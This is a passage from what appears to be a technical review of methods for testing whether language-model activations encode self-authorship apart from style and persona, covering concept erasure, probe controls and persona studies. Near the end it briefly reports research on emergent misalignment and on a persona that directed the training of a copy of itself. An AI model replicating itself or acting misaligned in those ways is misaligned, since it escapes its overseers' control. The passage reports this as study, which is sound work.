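Suppose each author's activations follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Let a be the difference between the two authors' averages, so that the best linear probe has a d-prime of ‖a‖/σ. If a has cosine c with the style direction s, projecting out s shortens it to

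‖a − (a·s)s‖ = ‖a‖ · √(1 − c²)

The noise in the other directions stays the same, so d-prime shrinks by the same factor:

d′ after = d′ before · √(1 − c²)

The AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts standard deviations on a bell curve back into a proportion. For a probe that starts with a d-prime of 3, the results are:

| Cosine c | Share of ‖a‖² along style | d′ after | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 0.98 |
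| 0.5 | 25% | 2.60 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.14 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.42 | 0.62 |

When the cosine between the style and authorship directions is 0.9, style accounts for 81 percent of the squared difference between the authors, yet removing it only lowers the AUC from 0.98 to 0.82. Authorship is mostly tied to style in this case, but many readers would take an AUC of 0.82 as proof that the two are mostly separate. It helps to report d-prime before and after removal as well as the AUC.

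An inaccurate style direction has the same effect. In the earlier example with 10,000 texts per style, the estimated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true one. If the authors differed only in that style, with a d-prime of 3, an ideal probe would still have an AUC of about 0.73 after the projection. With 200 texts per style, the AUC would be 0.97.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the formula holds for an ideal linear probe only if c is the cosine after rescaling the activations to make the noise equal in every direction. The ordinary cosine can be very misleading. If it is 0.9 but the noise along the rest of a is a tenth of the noise along s, the projection removes only about 2 percent of d-prime.

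### False survival

Suppose a model's texts are longer and more formal than another author's, and the two authors differ in no other way. The differences in length and formality each shift the activation by 2, in perpendicular directions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An authorship probe then has a d-prime of √8, or 2.83, and an AUC of 0.98.

A researcher who equates style with length projects out the length direction. The new probe has an AUC of 0.92, but it uses only formality, which is also part of style. If the style probe tests only for length, the checks at the end of the previous section all look reassuring. The style probe scores at chance, removing a random direction changes little, and a topic probe works as well as before. The researcher wrongly concludes that authorship is separate from style.

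### False disappearance

Now suppose that formatting shifts the first number of an activation by 0.4 and authorship shifts the second by 3, again with noise of 1. The authorship signal is real and does not depend on formatting, but the model wrote 95 of the 100 formatted texts and only 5 of the 100 plain ones.

If the researcher subtracts the average of all plain texts from the average of all formatted ones, the difference is (0.4, 0.9 × 3), or (0.4, 2.7). This "style" direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the authorship difference. After the researcher projects it out, a new probe has an AUC of about 0.52 on the whole collection. Among texts with the same formatting, the best possible AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.62. Estimating the direction within each author's texts would have given (0.4, 0), and removing that would have left the authorship signal intact.

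A style probe trained within each author's texts would reveal the mistake. Its AUC is 0.61 both before and after the projection, so the projection removed authorship but left formatting in place.

Comparing authors only on texts in the same style also helps, because some of the loss comes from comparisons across styles. In He and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, 73 percent of the linear probe's loss under LEACE came from pairs of images in which only one showed a chest tube. Among images without a tube, the AUC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.886 to 0.808, a smaller drop than in the whole collection.

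They also derived a way to forecast this part of the loss. If author and style have a correlation of φ in a symmetric table, and the authors' d-prime within each style is Δ, then after a perfect overall removal

AUC for typical pairs = Φ((1 − φ)Δ/√2)

A typical pair is a formatted text by the model and a plain one by the other author, in a collection where the model wrote most of the formatted texts. With φ = 0.6 and Δ = 3, the forecast is 0.80, compared with 0.98 for texts in the same style. The formula assumes that the removal keeps texts within a style in the same order, which is false in the two-number example above. But on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, forecasts made before the removal missed the loss from cross-group comparisons by only about 0.003 on average. A researcher can therefore estimate how large a drop to expect from the correlation alone.

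### A reasoning probe that fell to chance

A similar problem affects a general claim about probes in Sahoo, Jain and colleagues' *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026). They gave Qwen3-14B three sets of 250 reasoning tasks, each set from a different benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on the last input token at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy.

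The researchers then used regression to remove the effects of the task's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response from the activations. A new probe scored about 33.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. They concluded that the original probe had detected only the format of the tasks.

The drop can't support that conclusion, because each benchmark tests a single, different type of reasoning. Removing the benchmark labels therefore gives all three types of reasoning nearly the same average activation. *LEACE* proves that a linear classifier then has essentially nothing to learn from, so the drop would have occurred even if Qwen had a perfect internal representation of deduction.

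Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this in their limitations. They note that removing the benchmark labels may remove genuine signal, and leave a test that removes only option count and length to future work. Their other evidence is suggestive but limited:

- With only the four-option benchmarks, the probe remained nearly perfect, so it did not need the number of options.
- A classifier using only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3 percent. This is puzzling, because calling every two-option task abductive and every four-option task deductive would score 66.7 percent.
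- Pushing activations from one type of reasoning towards another fixed 40.0 percent of wrong answers, against 31.7 percent for random directions. The test used at most 15 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

The probe still quite likely used format, since the benchmarks differ in so many obvious ways, but the experiment can't show whether it used anything else. A better design would use several benchmarks for each type of reasoning, in overlapping formats, and test the probe on benchmarks left out of its training. An authorship study has the same problem if every author has a separate format, and it needs the same kind of design.

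A drop is more informative when the nuisance and the label only partly overlap. For example, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used the number of hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", to predict whether Qwen3-8B had answered a mathematics problem correctly. The AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after a regression removed the effect of output length. Length does not determine whether an answer is right, so the regression could have left a signal behind. The hedging words evidently added little to what length already predicted. But the model may write more when it is unsure, in which case length itself reflects uncertainty.

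### Removing style in increasing doses

A dose curve shows how the authorship signal changes as the researcher removes more style directions, retraining the probe each time. The signal should keep shrinking if the projection missed some aspects of style, and should level off if part of the signal is separate from style.

The AUC is a poor scale for this curve. Suppose ten perpendicular style features contribute equally to a d-prime of 3, and the authors differ in nothing else. Removing five of them lowers the AUC only from 0.98 to 0.93, and removing nine still leaves it at 0.75. The curve looks almost flat at first, as if most of the signal were separate from style. The square of d-prime is easier to interpret because the contributions of perpendicular features add up when the noise is equal in every direction. In this example, it starts at 9 and falls by 0.9 with each feature removed.

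The same plot should include the style probe trained within each author's texts, and a control that removes the same number of directions estimated from shuffled style labels. A flat authorship curve means little if the style probe's curve is also flat. The authorship curve may also level off because the researcher has run out of style features to measure. A fall to zero does not rule out false disappearance, since every removed direction may contain some authorship information.

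### Testing on unseen styles

The researcher can check for missed aspects of style by testing the probe on texts in a style that was used neither to find the style directions nor to train the probe. In the example of false survival, the probe relied on the model writing more formally than the other author. The researcher could instruct the model to write informally and the other author to write formally. If this exactly reversed the difference in formality, the probe's AUC would fall from 0.92 to 0.08.

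Reversing a suspected style cue is a much stronger test than choosing another style at random. In Laubrock's German texts, probes trained on news reversed their predictions on chat messages because the cues happened to differ between the two genres, but other genres may not differ in this way. A probe that passes may still rely on a habit that the author keeps in every style, such as a preference for certain punctuation. A probe may also fail because a real authorship signal takes a different form in the new style. Success on many deliberately varied styles is therefore good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on the style cues the researcher varied, and weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on others.

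### Planting a known signal

When the authorship signal disappears, the researcher needs to know whether the procedure would have preserved a real one. A simple test is to plant a signal and try to recover it:

1. Take texts by a single author, half formatted and half plain.
2. Divide them between two pretend sources, with the same correlation between source and formatting as in the real data.
3. Add a fixed vector to the activations of one pretend source.
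4. Run the whole procedure again, including the estimation of the style direction, and test whether a new probe can tell the sources apart among texts with the same formatting.

A planted signal with a d-prime of 1 should give an AUC of about 0.76 if it survives intact. If it vanishes, the disappearance of the real signal is not evidence about style. The pretend sources need to be correlated with formatting, as in step 2, because the fault in the example of false disappearance arises only when source and formatting are correlated. Without that correlation, the pretend sources would pass the test even with the faulty direction.

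Repeating the test with weaker planted vectors gives a detection limit, so a researcher can report, for instance, that the procedure would have found a separate signal with a d-prime of 0.5 or more. The vector's direction also matters, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to style, and projecting out style will hardly affect it. Planting vectors with cosines of 0.5 and 0.9 to the style direction shows how well the procedure preserves signals that overlap with style.

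### Nonlinear traces

A linear probe can fail to detect an authorship signal that is still in the activations. In He and colleagues' X-ray study, LEACE lowered a linear probe's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs by 0.176, but lowered a small neural network's by only 0.021, from 0.918 to 0.897. If a linear authorship probe falls to chance, researchers should therefore try a nonlinear probe before concluding that the signal is gone.

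However, a linear projection can leave a lot of style information that a nonlinear probe can detect, as it did with the face photographs. A nonlinear authorship probe may therefore succeed by using style.

A more flexible probe can also learn arbitrary rules. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they made a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing the tags. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

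| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but much better at memorizing. Shrinking the network reduced memorization with almost no loss of accuracy.

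*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble real language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. This makes selectivity hard to interpret as a measure of linguistic knowledge. The problem matters less when the aim is only to find out what a probe can memorize.

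A researcher could adapt the idea to style by sorting texts by length, tone and layout, giving each combination a random label, and training the nonlinear probe to predict the labels from the projected activations. If the probe succeeds on held-out sources, the activations still contain enough information about style to distinguish the combinations, and the probe may also be using style to predict authorship.

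Methods for removing nonlinear traces are improving. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) starts with a closed-form removal, then makes repeated small edits, guided by a classifier and restricted to the region where natural activations lie. It achieved the best results so far on nonlinear erasure. But Avitan notes that activations encode many correlated concepts, so removing one still risks damaging others. Stronger removal methods make the planted signal more necessary.

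### The objection to probe-based removal

An authorship signal can also falsely disappear even when a classifier could identify style perfectly without using authorship. This is the central argument of *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022). Its proof concerns maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples.

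Suppose the texts nearest the boundary have a style score of 1 or −1, and an authorship score of 0.5 or −0.5 with the same sign. A classifier that uses only style gets every text right, with a margin of 1. Tilting its direction to (0.89, 0.45), so that it also uses authorship, widens the margin to 1.12. If the other texts lie far enough from the boundary, training therefore favors the tilted direction, even though it is no more accurate. Projecting out the tilted direction removes some of the authorship signal, leaves some of the style signal and mixes the two. Further rounds of iterative nullspace projection can't undo this, and enough of them can erase everything.

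Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers that could not have been using the unwanted concept, because it was constant in their training data. Removing the concept should therefore have made no difference. In one test, a RoBERTa model judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the researchers removed information about negation words such as "nobody" and "never". The classifier eventually fell to random guessing at every nonzero correlation they tried between negation and contradiction. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

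Stopping the removal early did not reliably help. In a test with artificial sentences, the two labels agreed 80 percent of the time, as author and formatting do in the earlier 80/20 table. The removal made a clean classifier depend on the unwanted concept. When the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing that concept in a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

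These classifiers were frozen, so their failure doesn't prove that retrained ones would have failed too. But the test is easy to adapt to authorship. A researcher can train a probe to tell the authors apart using only plain texts, so that formatting can't help it, and then apply the projection to new plain texts without retraining the probe. A large drop in accuracy means the projection removed something other than formatting.

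Kumar and colleagues also propose a spuriousness score for data in which the two labels are correlated. It compares a classifier's accuracy on the unusual combinations with that of a clean one:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|

For an authorship probe, the unusual combinations are the model's plain texts and the other author's formatted ones. If the probe gets 60 percent of them right and a clean probe gets 90 percent, the score is 0.33.

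### Replies from later methods

LEACE avoids the tilted-classifier problem because it uses the average of each style instead of training a classifier. A few texts near a boundary have no special influence on an average. If author and style are balanced, the difference between the two averages contains no authorship signal, apart from sampling error.

If authorship and style are correlated, however, the difference between the averages also contains authorship, so removing it accurately does not help. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) addresses this by estimating the directions for the unwanted concept and the main task together. It repeats the clean-classifier test on a BERT model, with the addition of "!!" to a sentence as the unwanted concept. As the correlation increased, other methods did more damage to the main task,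 while the joint method could remove the concept and leave the main task's features in place.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, point out that earlier attempts to preserve the main task gave up the guarantee that linear classifiers cannot recover the removed concept. Their method, SPLICE, keeps this guarantee and leaves the covariance between the activations and the main label unchanged. In an authorship study, it would make the average activations of the two styles equal without changing the difference between the authors' averages.

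Holstege and colleagues prove that using SPLICE instead of LEACE makes no difference to a linear probe retrained without a penalty on large weights, so it doesn't prevent false disappearance in such a probe. Both methods delete the same directions, as does the simple projection. When He and colleagues tested this on their X-rays, the two methods' results for retrained linear classifiers never differed by more than 0.009. SPLICE matters more when the researcher keeps the original classifier or feeds the edited activations back into the model. Even then, a remaining difference between authors is no evidence that authorship is separate from style, because SPLICE is designed to preserve that difference.

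The later methods therefore address much of the objection to using classifiers, but when labels are correlated, researchers still need to estimate style within each author's texts. Kumar and colleagues themselves recommend the related approach of creating pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted concept.

### Whether the model uses what was removed

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing linguistic information from BERT's final activations and measuring how well the model could still predict words. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions instead. As another, they gave the correct linguistic labels back to the model and retrained its last step to see whether its performance recovered.

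A probe could tell with 85.1 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3 percent for always giving the most common answer. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent, so information that is easy to read can evidently be unimportant to the model's output. In contrast, removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy to 61.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7 percent.

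Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, so, as Kumar and colleagues objected, accuracy may fall even if the model never used the information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with better methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal, with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in parentheses.

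| Information removed | Iterative projection | Difference of means | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Iterative projection failed the control in two of the three tests, because removing random directions did even more damage than removing the targeted ones. It used 779 projections for grammatical relations, while the other two methods used 41 each. With the better methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, but the effects were far smaller than the original experiment suggested.

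The same design could test whether a model relies on style when it judges authorship. The researcher would project style out of the model's activations while it answers whether it wrote a text. As a control, the researcher would repeat the test, removing directions estimated from shuffled style labels instead. If both removals make the answers equally bad, the cause may be general damage to the activations rather than the loss of style information.

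## Separating the model from the persona it writes in

Texts that match in length, layout and tone can still be written in different personas. Persona is harder to control for than surface style because no program can measure it directly, and because a chat model writes almost everything as its default Assistant. A "self" direction found by comparing the model's text with human text may therefore mark any text that sounds like the Assistant, whichever model wrote it.

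To separate the two, a researcher has to vary them independently. Suppose a probe learns from texts that a model wrote as the Assistant, and then scores four kinds of new text:

| New text | Score if the probe tracks the model | Score if the probe tracks the Assistant persona |
|---|---|---|
| Own model as the Assistant | High | High |
| Own model as a pirate | High | Low |
| Other model as the Assistant | Low | High |
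| Other model as a pirate | Low | Low |

Only the model's own pirate texts and the other model's Assistant texts distinguish the explanations. As with style instructions, the model should read every text without the prompt that set the persona.

In the earlier notation, comparing two models in the same persona leaves only s − o, the difference between the models' own habits, because persona cancels just as the assistant register did. Now let p_A and p_B be the shifts that the Assistant and pirate personas add to the average activation. Comparing the same model in both personas gives

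(m + p_A + s) − (m + p_B + s) = p_A − p_B

This works only if a model's own habits stay the same in every persona. If those habits weaken when the model plays a pirate, the difference also contains part of s.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a description of the trait in words. It takes the difference between the average activations with and without the trait, just as for a style direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such vectors form within roughly the first 0.22 percent of OLMo-3's pretraining, long before the model is trained as an Assistant, and that these early vectors still work in the finished chat model.

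Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant itself among such directions. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as a gamer, an oracle and a ghost, and generated 1,200 responses for each. The models also answered the same questions as themselves. After a judge model had filtered out responses that didn't fit the character, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each character's responses. They defined the Assistant axis as

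axis = average for the default Assistant − average of the characters' vectors

The axis closely matched the direction along which the characters differed most, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Consultants and reviewers were near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were near the other end. Pushing activations away from the Assistant's end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When prompted to be an economist, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it replied that it came from São Paulo.

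An axis like this could easily produce a false "self" signal because it is so similar across models. The characters' positions along the main direction correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of the three models. A probe that uses this direction would give high scores to Assistant-like text from any of them.

The axis also reflects writing style, because each character's vector comes from that character's own responses. A pirate's vocabulary contributes to it along with the pirate's personality. To avoid this, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a cautious speaker, so the response's wording could not explain the difference in activations. The resulting persona subspace had an overlap of 0.18 with a style subspace, on a scale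 where identical subspaces score 1 and two random ones score about 0.0016. Persona and style are therefore mostly, but not entirely, separate in that model.

Nadaf's method finds the persona that a prompt names. An authorship probe often has to infer the persona from the text, and the directions for an inferred persona might differ from those for a named one. A researcher would need to check this before using the cleaner directions in an authorship study.

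### One model in 22 personas

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, by Asvin G., applies the first half of the test to a model's answers instead of to a probe. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote summaries in various personas, then judged whether it had written them. The claim rate is the probability the model gave to "Me" instead of "Someone else".

In a first experiment with ten personas, the default Assistant's claim rate was about 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries the model had written as the Assistant, 0.89 for those it had written as the librarian, and 0.05 for those it had written as the pirate. The model therefore denied writing some of its own summaries. It also claimed the base model's summaries at about the same rate as its own. Its answers evidently depended more on whether a summary sounded like the Assistant than on who had written it.

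In the main experiment, the model wrote as 22 personas, including a professor, a surfer, a samurai and Shakespeare. It summarized each of 30 news articles in one sentence as each persona. It then judged all the summaries once in each persona and once as the default Assistant. The model claimed each persona's summaries as its own most often when judging in that same persona, at an average rate of 0.78.

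Most other claims fell within two groups. The Assistant, librarian, professor, robot and academic tended to claim one another's texts, as did the poet, pirate, dragon and wizard. Claims between the groups were rare. Within the second group, claims often went only one way, as between the dragon and the pirate.

Asvin G. also measured each persona's distance from the Assistant in activation space, comparing the average activation under the prompt "You are [persona]" with the Assistant's average at layer 5 of 80. The Assistant rarely claimed text by distant personas, and across the 22 personas, distance had a correlation of −0.88 with its claim rate. With only 22 points, the usual 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.95 to −0.73. Layer 5 gave the strongest result, but the correlation was at least 0.74 in magnitude at every layer.

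This is strong evidence that persona affects which texts the model claims, but much weaker evidence that the model uses the distance to decide. A pirate prompt changes the activations and also fills the summary with pirate talk, and the model may be reacting only to the pirate talk. The study doesn't test whether word counts would predict the claim rates equally well.

### Entropy and authorship claims

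The claim rate also followed how predictable the model found the text, as measured by the entropy of its next-token predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

If two continuations have a probability of 0.5 each, H is 0.69. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33. Let H_e(text_g) be the average entropy when persona e reads a text by persona g. The entropy gap for persona p is then

ΔH_p = H_Assistant(text_p) − H_p(text_p)

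For example, if the Assistant averages 1.5 on the pirate's summaries and the pirate averages 0.9, the gap is 0.6. Across the 22 personas, the gap correlated at −0.81 with the Assistant's claim rate. The Assistant mostly disclaimed texts that were much less predictable to it than to their writer.

Low entropy alone does not explain why the model claims a text as its own. The model's predictions have very low entropy on passages it has memorized, such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, yet its claim rate for them was close to zero, possibly because it recognizes them. Asvin G. found that the same model was good at identifying famous authors from short passages, and that this ability shared several features with its recognition of its own text.

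The entropy gap also stops working when other personas do the judging. For a persona e judging a text by g, there are three obvious candidates for a predictor:

| Predictor | Formula | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the writer | H_e(text_g) − H_g(text_g) | Judges close to the Assistant |
| The judge's entropy alone | −H_e(text_g) | Judges close to the Assistant |
| Advantage over the Assistant | H_Assistant(text_g) − H_e(text_g) | Judges far from the Assistant |

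The gap to the writer had a correlation of −0.81 with the professor's claims and −0.76 with the librarian's, but it did not predict the claims of the pirate, dragon, wizard or Shakespeare. Those personas were more likely to claim a text when they found it more predictable than the Assistant did, whoever had written it. The distance between judge and writer in activation space also predicted claims poorly. Its correlation with them averaged only −0.26 and was positive for the conspiracy theorist.

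To test whether the Assistant was special, Asvin G. replaced it in the last formula with each of the 22 other personas. The Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 choices for seven of the eight judges most distant from it. For judges close to the Assistant, it ranked 15th to 22nd. The base model did little better, at 11th to 19th, so nothing plays the same role for Assistant-like personas.

A simple rule chose between the second and third predictors according to the judge's distance from the Assistant. On judges left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated moderately (0.47) with the actual claim rates, so the pattern is real but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

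### A likelihood-ratio interpretation

Asvin G. suggests that the model is comparing two hypotheses about the writer. If q_e(x) is the probability of a text x under the active persona, and q_Assistant(x) its probability under the Assistant, the comparison would use the log-likelihood ratio

log q_e(x) − log q_Assistant(x)

A high value favors "Me" and a low value favors "Someone else". The results don't fit the natural assumption that the alternative to the active persona is the persona that really wrote the text. The proposed reason is that a persona prompt adds a shift to the Assistant's activations. The model could then undo the shift to recover the Assistant, but it couldn't recover the dragon or the poet this way.

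The proposal is explicitly speculative, and the evidence for it is correlational. The predictors also use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was before it saw each token, whereas likelihood depends on which token came next. A text that the model predicts confidently but wrongly has low entropy and low likelihood. When the Assistant is the judge, the ratio is always zero, so the proposal needs some other comparison to explain the memorized texts and any others that the Assistant disclaims.

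One experiment in the study intervenes on the model. When Asvin G. pushed early activations along a direction associated with low entropy, but only at the tokens before the summary, the model's rate of claiming human summaries as its own rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The same push at the summary's own tokens did not make the model claim human text, and a strong push there in either direction made it disclaim its own summaries. Something related to entropy therefore affects the answers, but many mechanisms besides a comparison of likelihoods could use it.

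### Different models in the same persona

Llama wrote all the texts in that study except a few comparison texts, so the study provides little evidence on whether a model can tell its own writing as a librarian from another model's. G. and Lindsey tested this more directly by giving Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi models the same persona, first a pirate and then a scientist, and having each model read texts by all five. In both personas, each model had its lowest entropy on its own text. Persona therefore can't explain the whole difference between a model's own text and other text.

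Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also wrote and read text in eight personas. Its entropy was lower when the reading persona matched the writing persona, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. The base model showed a much weaker effect. So persona and model both affect entropy, and the Assistant has an advantage over other personas even when the model stays the same.

The remaining difference between models could still come from writing style. G. and Lindsey leave open whether the models respond to their writing style, to traits of the persona or to stored intentions. Two models given the same instruction to be a pirate may write differently. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) measured how much such models' writing can differ.

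Researchers ran a simulated social network in which five open models took turns playing 43 personas, each with a name, a short biography and sample posts. The models produced 145,090 posts and comments. A classifier using words and short runs of characters identified the model with 92 percent accuracy, and with 90 percent accuracy for personas absent from its training data. The same kind of classifier identified the persona only 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for guessing. When the researchers averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, the most similar other combination had the same model 92 percent of the time.

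Some of this was subject matter, such as "merkle root" and "audit trail", which were among the phrases most typical of gpt-oss-20b. But GLM-4's most typical phrases included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", which are closer to style. Giving models the same persona doesn't give them the same style, so this half of the test needs text baselines as much as any other comparison.

A model's preferences can identify it even in one-word answers, which leave almost no room for tone or layout. In *Forty Questions* (2026), 14 models answered 31 questions in one word each, in some runs with the prompt "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." The persona lowered the accuracy of picking out the right model from 94 candidates by 9 to 16 percentage points. But when the models answered every question four times, accuracy under a system prompt was 91 to 94 percent. The Ava prompt is a mild change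 of persona, because Ava is still an assistant.

Another experiment suggests that a persona can remain recognizable across models. In *persona self replication experiment*, a LessWrong forum post, a persona running on a fine-tuned GPT-4o directed the training of a copy on ordinary GPT-4o. The original persona then had trouble telling the copy from itself. The researchers also copied the persona to Llama 3.3 70B. If such a persona treats the copy's text as its own, its idea of "self" depends more on the character than on the weights.

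The evidence so far suggests that persona has a large effect on which texts a model claims, and that texts also carry traces of the model that wrote them when the persona is fixed. But of the two main studies, one tested claims of authorship on mostly Llama texts, and the other compared models but measured only entropy. Asking each model to judge librarian summaries by all five models would show whether the model-specific traces also affect its claims.

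A probe that works in several personas may still be detecting the Assistant, because a model doesn't completely stop being the Assistant when it plays a character. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 4B with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features. They compared the features active when the model answered as itself, played a role such as a teacher or a dog, and wrote a story. At the three layers they examined, roleplay shared 24 to 44 features with the Assistant, while stories shared one to seven. Features that made the model act more like the Assistant remained partly active in roleplay but were absent from stories at the middle and late layers.

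Characters in stories are a better test than roleplay alone. If a "self" probe works on the Assistant's answers and on roleplay but fails on stories by the same model, it may be detecting features that roleplay shares with the Assistant. Stories also differ from answers in style and format, so the researcher would need other models' stories for comparison.

### Projecting out persona

The remaining test is to project persona directions out of the activations and then train a new authorship probe. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test. Nadaf projected out a persona subspace to study misalignment. Doing this throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace made no difference. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses persona directions as inputs to probes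 for deception and sycophancy. Neither study tests authorship. Li and colleagues moved identical messages between roles and ruled out seven alternative explanations of their results, but persona was not one of them.

The test would show how much of an authorship signal depends on the persona directions, which changing the persona of the texts can't show on its own. It would be most useful for a probe that compares a model's own text with human text. If the new probe's accuracy fell to chance, the original signal probably came from the Assistant persona. If its accuracy stayed above chance and it also rejected text by other assistants, the case for a model-specific signal would be stronger.

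The persona direction could contain information about authorship, as a style direction can. Lu and colleagues computed each model's axis from that model's own responses. If a model's habits are stronger when it writes as the Assistant than when it plays another persona, such as a ghost, those habits become part of the axis. One precaution is to estimate the direction from texts that another model wrote, both as the Assistant and in other personas, while the model under study only reads them. The direction can then contain the habits of the model under study only if the other model shares them.

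Comparing two assistants provides a further check. If both wrote in the same persona, that persona doesn't distinguish them, so projecting it out should make little difference. A large drop would suggest that the persona direction contains something specific to one model, but it could also mean that their Assistant personas differ. In Lu and colleagues' work, the traits closest to the default Assistant included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma, but "diplomatic" and "supportive" for Llama. Differences like these belong to both the persona and the model, so no projection can assign them to just one.

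A single axis is unlikely to be enough, because Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, to cover 70 percent of the variation among characters. Removing the whole persona space would change the activations drastically, since it accounted for 19 to 34 percent of their variation on ordinary Assistant responses. The control should therefore remove the same number of directions, estimated from shuffled persona labels.

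The directions should also come from texts in the same language as the authorship texts. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the Assistant axis computed from Chinese had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one. Projecting out the English axis would therefore leave much of the Chinese one, and a probe on Chinese text could still use it.

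## Keeping the text fixed and changing only its stated source

Balancing style and persona still leaves differences that nobody thought to measure. A researcher can remove all of them by giving the model identical text every time and changing only the author that the context names. With a chat model, this means placing the text in an assistant, user or system message and comparing the activations. In the earlier notation, the tokens T stay fixed while the context C varies:

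difference = f(C_assistant, T) − f(C_user, T)

Both terms have the same words in the same order, and every copy has the same origin, so the difference can't come from length, vocabulary, tone, quality or the generator. It must come from the stated source or from something else that changes with the role marker, such as the text's position in the input.

The design therefore can't show whether a model recognizes text it generated. Let a be the average shift in the activations when the model under study wrote the text, and b the shift from an assistant marker. Three comparisons then give:

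- the model's own text in assistant messages minus other text in user messages: a + b
- the same text in assistant messages minus user messages: b
- the model's own text minus other text, all in user messages: a

Ordinary chat logs provide the first comparison, and a still includes style. Both shifts seem to matter in practice. In G. and Lindsey's entropy tests, placing text in an assistant turn lowered Llama's entropy, in addition to the effect of Llama having written the text.

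### One text in three roles

Li and colleagues built their October 2026 study around this design. They use "self-index" for a difference in activations that marks a message as belonging to the model's own role, and "self-reference" for the model's ability to say which messages are its own. They leave aside whether a model has experiences.

Each of the 150 texts is a deliberately dull, neutral description of 49 to 65 tokens, with no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions. One, for example, describes a ledger page with three entries. The texts come from only 30 templates, each with five versions that differ in their numbers. Half of the templates were used for fitting and the other half for testing. In the main test, the text is the first message in the conversation and a user message follows. A second arrangement puts a user's request before the text, so that it looks like a normal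 reply when it is attributed to the assistant.

To find out whether the assistant version stands apart, the researchers measured the distances between the activations for the three versions. If D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS are the assistant version's distances from each of them, then

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS)/2)

They computed R_U and R_S in the same way. Suppose the user and system versions are 2 apart, and the assistant version is 5 from the user version and 6 from the system version. Then R_A is 0.36, R_U is 1.71 and R_S is 1.25. The version farthest from the other two, here the assistant version, has the smallest ratio.

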